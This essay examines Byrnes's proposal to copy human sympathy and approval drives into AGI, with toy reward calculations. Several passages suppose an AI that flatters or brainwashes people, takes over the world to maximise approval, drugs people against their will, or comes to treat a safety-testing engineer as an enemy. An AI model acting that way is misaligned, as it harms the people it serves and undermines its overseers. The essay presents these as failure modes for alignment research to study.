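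He would edit human drives heavily, partly because an AI won't have a human upbringing and partly because those drives also give people teenage angst and bloodlust. He would keep two. The first, which he calls Sympathy Reward, makes another's pleasure feel good and another's suffering feel bad. The second, which he calls Approval Reward, makes it feel good when others think well of you, and grows into pride and norm-following. He would leave out the versions of these drives that people direct at enemies, which make an enemy's suffering enjoyable and a fight attractive. He argues that an AI without spite could still stand up to a bully, because it would sympathise with the victims and could plan accordingly.

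In *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety* (2017), David Jilk, Seth Herd, Stephen Read and Randall O'Reilly argued that if engineers imitate the essential computations of human thought, it makes sense to reason about the resulting AI much as one would about a person. They also thought that drives promoting social interaction might be essential for the AI's mental development and a good place to start in making it friendly.

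Byrnes thinks a mind can be intelligent without social drives, but Jilk and colleagues disagree. If they are right, a company that leaves these drives out will get a less capable AI, so it has a selfish reason to include them. If Byrnes is right, the company loses nothing it can measure by leaving them out. Even if Jilk and colleagues are right, an AI with a drive to seek people out might still treat them badly, as a con man who enjoys company does.

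### Many specific signals

Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist, comes to the same project through the study of learning. In an article for Asterisk magazine, he argues that AI researchers have largely mastered a learning system's architecture and learning rule but have neglected the signals that train it. Since 2016 he has held that evolution gave the brain many highly specific training signals. A reward for surviving or reproducing would come too late to teach a young animal anything, so evolution instead built rewards for things that help it survive and reproduce, such as warmth, play and exploration, and perhaps, in beavers, picking up sticks.

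He cites several findings in support. Fei Chen and colleagues reported in 2023 that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as expected if the brain has many innate teaching circuits. (These regions also control breathing and body temperature, so the variety alone doesn't show that the circuits teach.) Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the structure where the fly learns associations. The songbird evidence is stronger. A young bird memorizes an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times, and its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note comes closer to the remembered one. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals. So a brain can compute a reward by comparing its performance with a memory, and can switch that reward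 off in company.

If Marblestone is right, a programmer who writes three or four simple drives has left out most of the signals that animals needed. But animals had to evolve competence as well as sociability, and many of those signals may serve only competence. Decent values could require far fewer signals, and Byrnes wants to copy only two.

### The symbol grounding problem

Suppose a programmer wants the AI to feel bad when a friend is sad. In ordinary software, the programmer would attach a penalty to a variable for the friend's mood. A cortex that learns from scratch has no such variable. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes describes its knowledge as a huge number of unlabelled entries, each recording something like pattern 387294 implying pattern 579823 with a certain confidence. One of those patterns may stand for sadness, but it would have a different number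 in another brain, or in the same AI after a second training run.

Different regions of the cortex receive different kinds of data, so a pattern's location gives the genome some information, such as whether the pattern probably concerns sounds or sights. Byrnes gives an example of why this isn't enough. Hearing from Jun that Xiu finds you cute may feel very different from hearing from Jun that Fang does, yet the brain builds both thoughts from the same kinds of data. In Marblestone's example, a researcher who makes a mistake in front of an admired scientist feels ashamed, although no circuit in the brainstem represents scientists or admiration.

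The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad coined the term "symbol grounding problem" for the more general question of how symbols in a thinking system connect to what they stand for.

One partial answer to Byrnes's narrower problem is that a crude innate cue can start the process and learning can finish it. Marblestone describes a 2012 computer model of infant vision by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman. The model begins with a detector for one object setting another in motion, and labels the object that caused the motion as a hand. Once it can recognise hands, it infers where people are looking, using an innate face detector and the assumption that eyes tend to point towards hands. This works because hands and eyes are visible. It is much harder to find an innate cue for sadness, which isn't visible.

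### The circuit Byrnes proposes

Byrnes's answer is that the brain uses its own feelings as the cue. Suppose a woman called Zoe walks into the room, smiling.

Circuits in the brainstem detect a face, a voice or a human way of walking. They are crude, and the visual ones respond to fairly simple patterns of shape and motion. When one fires, it triggers what Byrnes calls the social attention reflex, which is fast and involuntary, like a startle.

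The brain also contains many small learners, each of which uses activity in the cortex to predict one innate reaction. Byrnes gives fear of spiders as an example. At first, only the sight of a scuttling spider makes you jittery. One of these learners then finds the cortical patterns that tend to accompany the jitters, and from then on you get jittery even if somebody just mentions that there is a spider behind you. The learner can produce this fear without learning what a spider is, because it only needs to learn which unlabelled patterns go with the jitters.

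Some predictors specialise in feelings and learn only while you are paying attention to your own body. When you are pleased and notice it, a "pleasure" pattern in the cortex and an innate pleasure signal in the steering subsystem are active together, so the predictor learns to associate them. Meanwhile, the cortex learns through its ordinary learning process that pleasure goes with smiling.

Now Zoe arrives and triggers the social attention reflex, which pulls your attention towards her and, for a fraction of a second, away from your own body. During that moment, your own feelings don't constrain the cortex's patterns for feelings, so the patterns settle into whatever fits the rest of your thoughts, which are about Zoe. Her smile weakly activates the "pleasure" pattern, and the predictor signals pleasure. The steering subsystem would normally treat this signal as being about you, but while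 the reflex is active, it treats the signal as being about her. Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation, though he adds that it needn't involve imagining Zoe's point of view and may be only a learned association between Zoe and a feeling.

On this account, social drives can respond directly only to what others seem to feel. If you imagine that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, the steering subsystem cannot respond to the thought, because it has signals for pleasure, pain and goosebumps but none for saxophones.

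Finally, a friend-or-enemy setting determines whether Zoe's feelings are good news. One can write the result roughly as

reward = F × A × P

where P is how pleased Zoe seems, with displeasure counting as negative, F is +1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy, and A is how much seems to be at stake in dealing with her. If Zoe seems to be in pain, with P at −0.5, and A is 1, you receive −0.5 if she is a friend and +0.5 if she is an enemy. The same circuit therefore produces compassion and spite.

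Byrnes thinks it also produces the desire for approval. People trigger your social attention reflex most strongly when they look you in the eye or speak to you, and at those moments they are usually thinking about you. If you sense that they are pleased, they are usually pleased with you, and you learn to seek that.

### How much of this is established

Byrnes is extremely confident in the two-subsystem picture, the innate detectors and the predictors, and fairly confident in the parts that involve attention and simulation. He regards the specific drives as speculative and oversimplified at best. Many evolutionary psychologists would dispute the two-subsystem picture.

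The parts do have support individually. The abstract of the preprint version (May 2026) lists visual detectors in the superior colliculus (a region of the midbrain), supervised learning in the amygdala, and brainstem signals that control attention and the rate of learning. The argument for innate detectors is also strong, because nearly all animals have inborn ways of mating with, fighting or caring for their own kind, and these require some inborn way of recognising it.

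Byrnes conjectures that the brain assembles these parts into a circuit for reading other people's feelings. Nobody has found the social attention reflex. He guesses that it is somewhere in the hypothalamus, and in April 2026 he withdrew a suggestion about which side was likelier. He names five or six possible places for the predictor that reads feelings and says he really doesn't know where it is. The following month he rewrote the middle of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* to remove errors and muddled thinking. He suggests finding the brainstem's face detector, tracing where its output goes, and studying those targets one by one. Marblestone, who is sympathetic, warns that testing such ideas without a better map of the brain would be a somewhat undirected search.

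A commenter suggested a simpler theory to Byrnes, in which the brain has innate responses to facial expressions, so that a smile is rewarding without any simulation. Byrnes replied that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. This counts against a theory based only on faces, but blind people can hear laughter and sobbing, and the brain could have innate responses to those sounds too. Byrnes allows that rats that help each other may simply find a happy squeak rewarding.

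A drive that responds to smiles and laughter would appeal to engineers because software that detects them is easy to make. But drugging people to make them smile could satisfy this drive, as it could LeCun's term for joy in nearby people. An AI that responded to what it believed people felt would at least have to believe they were happy, though it might believe that of drugged people too.

### Three things to build

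Knowing the human circuit wouldn't settle how to build one. In his 2026 notes, Byrnes lists three ingredients that an AI would need.

It would need concepts that correspond to human emotions, connected to labels that the reward function can read. He considers three ways to get them:

- Programmers could give the AI human-like emotions of its own and copy the brain's method of finding the matching concepts.
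- They could let the AI watch people for a long time, for instance on YouTube, until it formed concepts of their emotions, and then go into its learned model to find and label them.
- They could write the concepts by hand.

He suspects that writing them by hand doesn't make much sense. Listing emotions is easy, but the AI also has to learn how grief, for example, looks and sounds and what tends to cause it. He leans towards labelling, though a brain-like AGI would keep learning after the programmers had finished, so their labels might go out of date. All three methods would benefit from a complete account of how human emotions work, which nobody has. He thinks one might come from a full wiring map of a human brain and a great deal of work to interpret it.

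The AI would also need to use these concepts when it notices or thinks about people. He can think of only one plausible plan for this, which is to copy the brain. The programmers would install detectors for faces and voices, use them to steer the AI's attention, and make any attention to people mildly rewarding.

Lastly, the thoughts would have to trigger the rewards, and Byrnes again sees no alternative to copying. Videos of people could train Sympathy Reward but not Approval Reward, because the people in them have no opinion of the AI. Training Approval Reward would require the AI to talk to live people who were pleased or displeased with its work. The programmers could choose whose approval counted by using a classifier to recognise particular people.

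### Missed people and false alarms

A detector can fail to fire for somebody who matters, or fire for something that doesn't. Byrnes treats both as errors in the AI's moral circle, the set of beings whose feelings it cares about. The AI might care as little about people the detector misses as most of us care about bacteria. If the detector fires for teddy bears, the AI might use resources on their welfare that it could have used to help people.

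Suppose an AI has 200 encounters with people in a day and 800 with other things, such as dolls, posters, statues and cats. Its person detector misses 2% of the people and fires wrongly on 5% of the other things. It then fires 196 times for people and 40 times for other things, so about one firing in six is wrong.

The proportion of wrong firings depends on the AI's surroundings as well as on the detector. If only 20 of the 1,000 encounters were with people, the same detector would fire about 69 times, about 49 of them wrongly. An AI that worked in a warehouse full of dolls would get most of its training in sympathy from dolls. The programmers could make the detector stricter, so that it fired at only 1% of things that aren't people but missed 10% of people. In the original surroundings, false alarms would then fall from 40 to 8, and missed encounters with people would rise from 4 to 20.

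The detector's misses matter more if they fall on the same person. If it misses people at random, someone it misses in the morning will almost certainly set it off in the afternoon. But suppose it relies on moving faces and natural speech, and all four missed encounters are with one man whose face is paralysed and who speaks through a synthesiser. The detector may then miss him every time, even though it is 98% accurate on people overall. The AI would still know that he was a person and could predict what he would say and do, but seeing him in pain wouldn't feel bad to it.

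Besides wasting resources, false alarms could give the AI an incentive to produce whatever triggers them. If a doll with a painted smile sets off the detector and seems pleased, the AI can earn Sympathy Reward by making more dolls, which are easier to please than people. Byrnes's circuit contains a partial safeguard. The detector only makes the steering subsystem treat the next report as being about somebody else, and the content of that report depends on how the cortex interprets the doll. The cortex of an AI that knew dolls feel nothing might therefore report no feelings. But this safeguard doesn't fully work in people, since readers who know that the hero of a novel doesn't exist can still feel a little of the hero's anger.

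Human moral circles also vary far more than human brainstems presumably do. People disagree about whether to care about flies, and some stop seeing bees as little machines after reading a blog post or after their friends begin to care about bees. Byrnes speculates that until around 1300–800 BC, people in the Near East generally experienced realistic images as alive, which would explain why Mesopotamians fed and dressed their statues and took them to visit other idols. This is a bold guess, since nobody can examine those people's minds, but the disagreement over flies is easy to observe today. Even if an AGI had a perfect copy of the human detectors, much of its moral circle would still depend on its experience and social influences.

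Designers also have to decide which of the drives' responses count as mistakes. Byrnes's gut feeling is that an AGI should care specifically about people, and that animals would then do well to the extent that people want them to. He adds that people mostly do want this when it requires no sacrifice. But animal suffering is often a by-product of something people want cheaply, such as meat, so anyone who thinks that animals matter in themselves would see his proposal as deliberately excluding a very large group from the AGI's direct concern.

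### An AI with different feelings

The next part of the circuit uses the AI's own feelings to infer other people's. This works between humans because they have much the same feelings for much the same reasons, but an AI's feelings might differ from human feelings or have different causes.

Programmers might give an AI a strong dislike of being confused, because this makes it a good researcher, but no equivalent of pain, fear or grief. Nearly all its displeasure would then come from unsolved problems, so its predictor for displeasure would learn to respond to the patterns for confusion. If the AI met a child happily struggling with a jigsaw puzzle, it would associate the child with confusion, register displeasure and finish the puzzle. If it met a dying patient who understood her illness perfectly, it would not register anything wrong, because she is not confused.

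The detector worked in both cases, and so did Sympathy Reward. The AI wanted to relieve suffering and was mistaken about who was suffering. It might describe grief very well, since its cortex could learn what grieving people say and do, but that description would have no connection to its reward.

Such a mismatch would be hard to rule out by checking the AI's emotions against a list. In *Two paths forward*, an essay in his introductory series, Byrnes warns that nobody expects innate circuits to match English emotion words one for one. A programmer could give an AI a circuit labelled "sadness" without giving it sadness.

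Deliberate editing could cause the same trouble. Byrnes would like to keep the friend-or-enemy setting permanently at friend, with good reason. He suggests that in people the setting may shift towards friend when somebody brings good things, such as food when you are hungry, and perhaps towards enemy when somebody brings bad ones. If an AI followed that rule, it could come to treat an engineer who interrupts its work every day for safety tests as an enemy, and it would then find the engineer's distress rewarding.

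Fixing the setting at "friend" would prevent this, but the AI would then never feel spite and might be unable to recognise it in others by simulation. Byrnes admits that leaving out any major human emotion could disrupt the circuit in this way. He wonders whether an AI might need a very small amount of spite, perhaps only during training, but hopes that some other method could work instead. Nobody yet knows how much less accurate the drive could become without spite.

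### Whether later learning would help

Some of these errors would probably fade. A commenter asked Byrnes whether a man exploring a basement alone would become afraid of exercise bikes if a spider landed on one. Byrnes thought he might, very slightly, because his brain would treat the bike, the basement and the lighting as weak evidence of danger. Later encounters with harmless bikes would cancel the effect. But if spiders jumped out at him from five bikes in five different places, he would develop a noticeable fear of bikes.

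The detector's random mistakes should fade like the single spider, while its systematic ones would build up like the five. Learning could also make the social attention reflex fire for the man with the paralysed face, even though the original detector never did. After thousands of encounters, the reflex's predictor may have connected it to the AI's general concept of a person, and the AI knows that he is one.

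However, the predictors could also preserve an error after its cause had gone. Let P be how strongly a predictor forecasts the social attention reflex when the AI sees a doll, and let s be the signal it learns from. The predictor could learn by the same rule as the critic that rated the café, moving P a tenth of the way towards s each time. Ten false alarms, each with s at 1, then raise P from 0 to about 0.65. Suppose the programmers then repair the detector so that dolls no longer set it off. If the steering subsystem sends a signal of 0 whenever the AI sees a doll, ten more dolls reduce P to about 0.23, and it keeps falling. But the steering subsystem doesn't always send its own signal. An earlier version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* describes how a prediction can itself trigger the reaction it predicts. In that case s equals P, so the rule doesn't change P, which remains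 at about 0.65 however many dolls the AI sees.

Whether the repair works therefore depends on how often the steering subsystem overrides its predictors. Their errors would become permanent if it never did, but an AI whose steering subsystem always overrode them would be limited to its crude detectors and could never learn to care about the man with the paralysed face.

The predictors that detect feelings could also learn the wrong lesson from watching other people. When you watch a friend burn her hand, your cortex's "pain" pattern is active, but your own body sends no pain signal. If the predictor learned from this moment, it would weaken the link between the pattern and pain, and after enough such moments other people's pain would no longer affect you. Byrnes's circuit avoids this because the predictor stops learning whenever your attention is away from your own body.

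Pausing the predictor's learning protects sympathy, but it also prevents the predictor from correcting its misreadings of other people. If the AI that disliked confusion watched a thousand children enjoy jigsaw puzzles, its cortex would learn that they smile and ask for more, but its predictor would receive no signal that it had misread them. The predictor could learn otherwise only if the AI's own emotional reactions were different.

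Indifference can also reinforce itself. Sympathy Reward makes it unpleasant to think about a suffering friend, and the easiest way to stop the feeling is to think about something else. People who work with traumatised patients sometimes burn out and leave, and some people drop a friend who is always miserable. Byrnes doesn't think an AI could simply decide to believe its friend was happy, because the cortex learns beliefs from prediction, not reward. But the AI could direct its attention elsewhere. The less it looked at somebody in pain, the less often its detector could fire, and the less its predictors would learn to associate that person with sympathy.

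The programmers could keep correcting the AI throughout its life by labelling what is a person and what is a doll. In his notes, Byrnes describes a dilemma about when to stop. If they continue, new technology will eventually create situations where the labels no longer match what the programmers meant. A labelling program written for people and dolls may mislabel a lifelike robot or a scanned human brain running on a computer, and the AI will learn the mistake. If they stop, the AI will keep learning facts, and as its picture of the world changes, the old labels may no longer mean what they once did.

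Byrnes finds both choices intuitively unacceptable and says he has repeatedly reconsidered them without settling the question. For now he mostly favours continuing the corrections, as already happens with people. But people are usually corrected by others who understand the world about as well as they do, whereas a very capable AI would be corrected by programmers, or a labelling program, that understood its world less well than it did.

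## Copying human social drives: errors of strength and balance

Programmers could build an AI whose detectors fire for people and not for dolls, and whose feelings are close enough to ours that it recognises grief. It could still come to want something terrible, because what a mind wants also depends on the relative strengths of its drives.

### What sympathy wants by itself

Byrnes thinks that, to a first approximation, an AI with Sympathy Reward would come to want people to have more pleasure and less displeasure. This desire is consequentialist, since it concerns how people end up feeling and not how they got there. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he imagines that a superintelligence with no other social drive might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, or kill everyone and fill the universe with whatever material feels the most pleasure. He can think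 of worse futures, but he believes the vast majority of people would reject both of these.

Such an AI may fully understand that people object to the tables. But their objection matters to it only as a kind of displeasure, which the heroin also removes.

Byrnes sees the same pull in humans. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he argues that sympathy gives us some motive to interrupt a struggle that somebody finds meaningful, to slip an antidepressant into a friend's drink, or to put unhappy people into machines that simulate a happy life, even against their stated wishes. Other motives usually outweigh this one. He also cites lobotomies. Doctors had other reasons for performing them, so they are weak evidence about sympathy, but they show that people can do drastic things to patients in the name of relieving their suffering.

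Too much sympathy also causes more ordinary mistakes, such as helping the person in front of you in a way that harms somebody else, or relieving a person's distress today in a way that leaves them worse off next year. Byrnes considers this the main truth in Paul Bloom's book *Against Empathy* (2016). An AI tutor with very strong sympathy might give a frustrated pupil the answer every time. Pupils would also learn to look frustrated, because people can partly control a sympathetic mind by acting unhappy.

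### What approval adds

Approval Reward is supposed to restrain sympathy. Most people strongly disapprove of drugging others against their will. An AI that had often felt good when people approved of it, and bad when they didn't, would come to feel bad when it imagined their disapproval, so a plan to drug somebody would feel shameful while the AI was still considering it. Byrnes thinks respect for other people's wishes develops in the same way.

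The two drives also support each other. Looking away from someone who is suffering would stop the pain of sympathy, yet people don't always do it. Byrnes thinks this is partly because we enjoy picturing ourselves as compassionate, since others would admire it. If he is right, weakening Approval Reward to make an AI less vain might also make it stop paying attention to people in pain.

He finds the effects of Approval Reward harder to work out than those of Sympathy Reward, and their combined effects harder still. A toy example shows one reason.

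### Help or heroin

Suppose an AI gives each of its plans a score:

score = w × (human pleasure) + (pride)

An AI whose sympathy has strength w is deciding what to do about an unhappy man. Ordinary help would give him 10 units of pleasure and the AI 8 units of pride. Drugging him by force would give him 100 units of pleasure, but the AI would be ashamed, so its pride would be −50.

| | Score for help | Score for drugging | The AI's choice |
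|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.6 | 14 | 10 | help |
| w = 0.7 | 15 | 20 | drugging |
| w = 0.6, with a drug ten times as pleasant | 14 | 550 | drugging |

Drugging people gives 90 more units of pleasure than helping them, but 58 fewer units of pride. The AI therefore switches from helping to drugging when w, the weight on pleasure, reaches about 0.64 (90w = 58). Below that, pride keeps it from drugging anyone and it behaves like a decent person, so its programmers could test it at 0.6 for years without seeing any sign of trouble.

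Then somebody invents a drug that gives 1,000 units of pleasure. The AI now switches when 990w = 58, or w is about 0.06, so a setting of 0.6 is ten times too high, even though the AI's drives, including its pride, haven't changed. The safe setting depends on which drugs exist, and a very capable AI might invent the new one itself.

### What the sum assumes

The formula treats sympathy and pride as amounts of the same thing, so enough pleasure can always make up for any amount of shame. It also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that a tenfold increase in pleasure makes the sympathy motive for the plan ten times as strong. If the AI's sympathy stopped responding above 20 units, for instance, the AI would switch only at a w of 5.8, and the new drug would make no difference.

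But limiting sympathy for one person doesn't limit how many people the AI can drug. Suppose a plan to drug a thousand people brings a thousand times the pleasure of a plan to drug one but only ten times the shame, and helping a thousand people brings ten times the pride of helping one. With the original drug and no limit on sympathy, the AI would then switch at a w of about 0.006. Human sympathy doesn't grow in proportion to the number of people either, which may help keep us safe. An engineer who corrected this as a flaw would need to make pride grow as fast as sympathy.

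The formula also lets the programmers adjust w, which may have no equivalent in the human brain. Byrnes's proposed circuit produces both rewards, so if the programmers copied it and made it twice as strong, both rewards would double and the balance between them would stay the same.

Even if the programmers copied the circuit perfectly, the AI's experience could still upset the balance between its drives, since videos can train sympathy but not approval. An AI that had watched a million hours of video and had a thousand hours of conversation might have well-developed sympathy and very little pride.

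### If pride judges the plan and not its result

If the −50 for pride were a prediction of how much people will approve in the end, the AI could change it by drugging the man and also making him and everybody else grateful for it. Pride would then be +50, and drugging would beat helping even when w is 0.

Byrnes argues in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) that pride doesn't work like this. IDA is a training method proposed by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, and Byrnes doesn't think it would work well. The essay borrows a distinction from the AI safety researcher Abram Demski. An AI that tries to get high ratings from a person has a reason to manipulate them, but an AI that lets the person judge each plan beforehand doesn't, because somebody who hasn't been brainwashed will usually give a low rating to a plan for brainwashing them.

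No human could judge every plan an AI considers. Even a person going about an ordinary day considers several plans a second, and an AI doing useful work would consider billions or trillions. So the judge has to be inside the AI, and Byrnes thinks people already have such a judge. In his example, Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex wants Hugh's approval and might be able to get it by trickery. But as soon as Alex thinks of the trick, Alex imagines Hugh being appalled, so the plan seems bad to Alex even if the real Hugh would never find out. The admired person may even be a cartoon character, which can't be tricked into approving of anyone.

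On this reading, the AI can't turn −50 into +50 by planning to change people's opinions later, which removes the worst way for the sum to fail. But the −50 is still added to everything else, so 1,000 units of pleasure still outweigh it. Byrnes admits that Alex might carry out the trick anyway if other considerations outweighed what he imagines Hugh would think.

The AI's choice then depends on how it combines the two. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021), Byrnes had suggested mixing desires of different kinds, using the example of an AI that wants there to be lots of paperclips and also wants humans to remain in control. It would rate each plan on both counts and combine the ratings by "weighted average or something more complicated". With a weighted average, enough paperclips can outweigh a loss of human control. A veto would be safer. If the AI rejected every plan with pride below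 −20, it would never drug the man by force, however pleasant the drug became.

But a veto only stops plans the AI finds very shameful. Suppose it could add something mildly cheering to the man's tap water, which would give 60 units of pleasure and a pride of −15. The veto would allow this plan, which scores 21 at a w of 0.6, compared with 14 for help.

The imagined judge may also fail to react to something new. Demski worried that a judge inside the AI wouldn't understand its more advanced plans, and Byrnes gives the example of a plan for futuristic nanotechnology. The same could happen with new ways of changing people's moods. Imagined Hugh has an opinion about heroin, but he may have none about a treatment that nobody has invented yet, so the AI would feel no shame about using it. Such a treatment could increase the pleasure and remove the penalty at the same time.

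One reader of Byrnes's essay asked what would correct the imagined approval if it drifted away from what is good. Byrnes replied that the essay describes something some people do and contains no plan for making AI safe. He believes that some people act on their self-image even when they are confident that those they care about most will despise them for it. If so, brains can produce this kind of motive, but that doesn't show how to keep it from drifting.

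An AI guided by approval might handle crude cases well. Arbital's *Act based agents* argues that such an AI needs only the vaguest understanding of humans to guess that its user wouldn't approve of being killed. It could probably also guess that people wouldn't approve of being drugged by force. The additive in the tap water is a harder case, because people's real opinions about it might be mixed.

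The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* argues that rational people don't have final goals. It says they act from practices, which have their own standards for acting well, and that AIs should do the same. Such an AI wouldn't weigh pleasure against pride. But an AI with copied human drives would still have the problem, because a mind with Sympathy Reward in its reward function will learn to want people to feel pleasure unless something prevents it.

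### What goes wrong with approval

Approval Reward would also cause trouble. An AI that mainly wants people to be pleased with it now will flatter them. Byrnes imagines asking such an AI for a plan to make superintelligence safe. It would try to produce a plan that convinces the person asking, but that plan could be wrong. He points out that experts on this subject disagree all the time, so some of them must already believe in plans that won't work.

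An AI that wants people's approval has a reason to be honest if it cares about their later approval too, because people often discover flattery. Suppose it reviews an engineer's design for a bridge and finds a flaw. If it points out the flaw, the engineer's approval is −1 today and +5 once the bridge is standing, for a total of 4. If it praises the design, the engineer's approval is +2 today and −10 when the bridge falls down, for a total of −8. The AI will praise the design if it counts only today's approval, but will point out the flaw if it counts the total.

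The AI may have a third plan, which is to take control of what the engineer thinks. If it could do that, it might get +10 whatever happened to the bridge. Taking a longer view therefore stops the flattery but gives a powerful AI a motive to do something worse. Byrnes expects an AI that maximised long-term approval to try to take over the world and brainwash people. It might even modify their brains so that they could admire it more than any human can admire anything.

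Pride in being helpful doesn't solve this either if the AI has the usual idea of helpfulness. Most people don't think it is kind to keep arguing with someone who has asked to drop the subject, even when that person is making a serious mistake, so an AI with this kind of pride would stop arguing about the bridge when asked.

People also tend to approve of visible concern more than of results. *Social drives 1* discusses what the blogger Jai jokingly named the Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics, the habit of blaming anyone who gets involved with a problem and doesn't completely solve it. Someone who slightly improves a problem may be blamed more than people who did nothing, but can escape the blame by giving everything they have and weeping in public about how little it was. Byrnes explains this as a way of looking for friends, because a person who is visibly overwhelmed by your suffering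 will probably help you. An AI that learned its pride from such reactions might avoid problems that it could only partly solve, or make a show of distress about them.

### Two ways to become proud of honesty

Byrnes wants an AI to take pride in honesty itself, so that it doesn't flatter or manipulate people. He describes two ways people come to be proud of something, using the example of a man called Bob who becomes a wine connoisseur.

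On the person-first route, Bob's friends and favourite celebrities admire people who know about wine. Bob notices that they are pleased when he talks about it, and eventually he feels proud of his knowledge even when alone. On the desire-first route, Bob loves drinking wine. He gets excited when other people enthuse about it, the excitement turns into admiration for them, and he becomes proud of being the sort of person they would admire.

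The person-first route seems easier for programmers to control, because they can choose whose approval counts. They could make the AI admire Hugh and let Hugh reward its honesty. But they can't choose what the AI learns to want from his approval. Suppose Hugh approves of 100 answers, some of which are dishonest but please him. If all 100 pleased him but only 85 were honest, the AI will learn to want Hugh to be pleased.

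Byrnes considered stopping this part of the AI's learning early, while it was still winning approval by honest means, but he doubts there would be such a stage. How honest the AI seems affects how Hugh reacts a second later, so a learner that predicts reactions will more easily learn about seeming honest than about being honest.

He prefers the desire-first route, in which the programmers would make the AI dislike being confused and enjoy understanding things. It would then come to admire people who explain things clearly and truthfully, and take pride in doing so itself. He thinks this is how he became scrupulous about honesty and keen to share what he has worked out.

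A dislike of confusion isn't enough to make an AI honest with others, because a liar isn't confused by his own lie. It gives the AI a reason to find out the truth, but any capable agent has that reason anyway, as Byrnes says, and a ruthless one would keep the truth to itself. To become honest with others, the AI has to care about their confusion as well as its own.

Byrnes describes an eight-year-old who begs a bored adult to watch him beat a video game and is overjoyed when the adult does, despite having just heard that the adult doesn't care. Byrnes used to think this kind of motive came from assuming that others share our tastes. If it depended on that mistaken belief, a clever AI would soon correct the belief and lose the motive. He now leans towards the explanation that thoughts about your own enjoyment spill over into thoughts about the other person, without any false belief. This spillover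 would be more likely to survive in a very intelligent mind. He is still quite uncertain about this explanation, and this route to the motive seems to depend heavily on it.

The strength of the drive also matters. An AI that disliked confusion far more than anything else might interpret other people's feelings in terms of confusion, like the AI in the previous section that finished a happy child's jigsaw puzzle. The drive would have to be strong enough to make the AI proud of honesty but weak enough not to distort its sympathy. Nobody knows whether any single strength would do both.

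Byrnes calls the scheme crazy and convoluted, and says he would never have thought of it without the human example. He sometimes finds this encouraging, since there may be better ideas that nobody has noticed, but at other times the thought of relying on the scheme terrifies him. His evidence is mostly introspection about one unusually honest man. His argument against the person-first route is stronger and doesn't depend on introspection. An AI that learns from somebody's approval has no reason to distinguish honesty from anything else that pleases them.

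He would still let the AI want approval from real people, because it is supposed to share its discoveries with them and because he thinks wanting their approval can also produce good things, such as respect for democratic fairness. He calls the result a messy balance between motives.

### Taking out the bad parts

Some human drives seem unnecessary for an AI. Byrnes wants to remove spite, although the AI might then fail to recognise it in others. He suspects that the friendly and hostile versions of the drives use different groups of cells in the hypothalamus, which would make them easier to separate.

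One reader disagreed, suspecting that whatever makes an AI treat some people as allies will also make it treat others as adversaries, and that a more capable AI would increasingly resist attempts to separate the two tendencies. The reader didn't describe a mechanism, and a missing reward doesn't normally reappear. Removing spite would stop an AI from enjoying people's defeat, but the AI could still compete with them for money or computers that it needed for something else.

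Spite may also be useful. When another reader asked why people punish those who break harmless rules, Byrnes suggested that getting angry at a rule-breaker shows your friends that you value the rule. The anger involves treating the rule-breaker as an enemy for a while. An AI that could never treat anyone as an enemy might follow every rule itself but care little whether other AIs did. It could still report a cheat after working out that cheating does harm, as Byrnes says of standing up to bullies, but only if it cared about the harm.

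Status-seeking is harder to remove. Byrnes lists it among the human traits that we probably don't want in an AI, but he traces much of it to the same circuit that produces norm-following. He says that Approval Reward makes people feel proud and want to seem impressive. If so, programmers can't simply delete the wish for status and keep the pride.

The programmers could weaken the whole drive. In the drugging example, suppose they halve the AI's pride so that it seeks less admiration. Helping now brings 4 units of pride and drugging brings −25, so the AI switches from helping to drugging when 90w = 29, or at a w of about 0.32. At a w of 0.6, helping scores 10 and drugging scores 35, so the AI would drug the man, even though it would seek less status as intended.

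Byrnes thinks most of the other human social drives, including play, loneliness and love, are of little use for AI safety. But he granted to a reader that leaving them out could matter if the AI ended up in charge. Unless it deferred to people, anything missing from its values might be missing from the future forever. For example, someone who removed playfulness because it didn't seem to make the AI safer could be making that choice for everyone who came later.

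### Is there a safe setting in the middle?

In much of *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes argues with himself, as both a pessimist and an optimist. One point of dispute is whether any mixture of the two drives would stay safe.

The pessimist worries that the desire for human pleasure will win in the end. An AI that wanted blissful humans and also wanted to follow social norms might slowly change the norms, even unintentionally, until people accepted bliss. The toy example suggests that this might not take long. At a w of 0.6, the AI prefers drugging once its pride in the plan rises from −50 to above −46, so opinion has to soften by less than a tenth. At a w of 0.3, pride would have to rise to −19. The pessimist has a good point, particularly about an AI whose programmers set its sympathy close to the limit.

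An AI that took pride in the long-term effects of its conduct would notice that it was gradually shifting human culture, think this was bad, and stop. But it might not stop if it were proud of each separate act, because each small step may look respectable.

The pessimist points out that human culture has drifted a long way with hardly anyone intending it. The optimist answers that no one is in charge of human culture, whereas a single dominant superintelligence could plan ahead. This is true, but foresight can serve any of the AI's desires. The AI could use it to prevent drift, but also to find ways to increase pleasure that don't conflict with its pride. The optimist also assumes that there is only one such AI. Several AIs responding to one another could drift much as people do.

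The pessimist then objects that the optimist first called pride safe because it doesn't aim at future results, and now relies on it to protect the future. The optimist replies that Approval Reward produces desires of both kinds, and that they fit together in the story the AI tells about its own life. The AI can want to be honest today and also want to be the sort of AI that helps bring about a good future. This doesn't seem to be a contradiction, since plenty of people want both. But the pessimist is right that the two desires will sometimes conflict, and that nothing guarantees the AI will then give the future enough weight. The optimist can only answer that it might, and that a plan that might work is better than none.

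The optimist then tries a stronger argument. Arbitrarily strong sympathy would make the AI care only about bliss, while arbitrarily weak sympathy would have no effect, so there should be a range in between where sympathy has an important effect without overriding everything else. The pessimist accepts this argument but says it isn't airtight.

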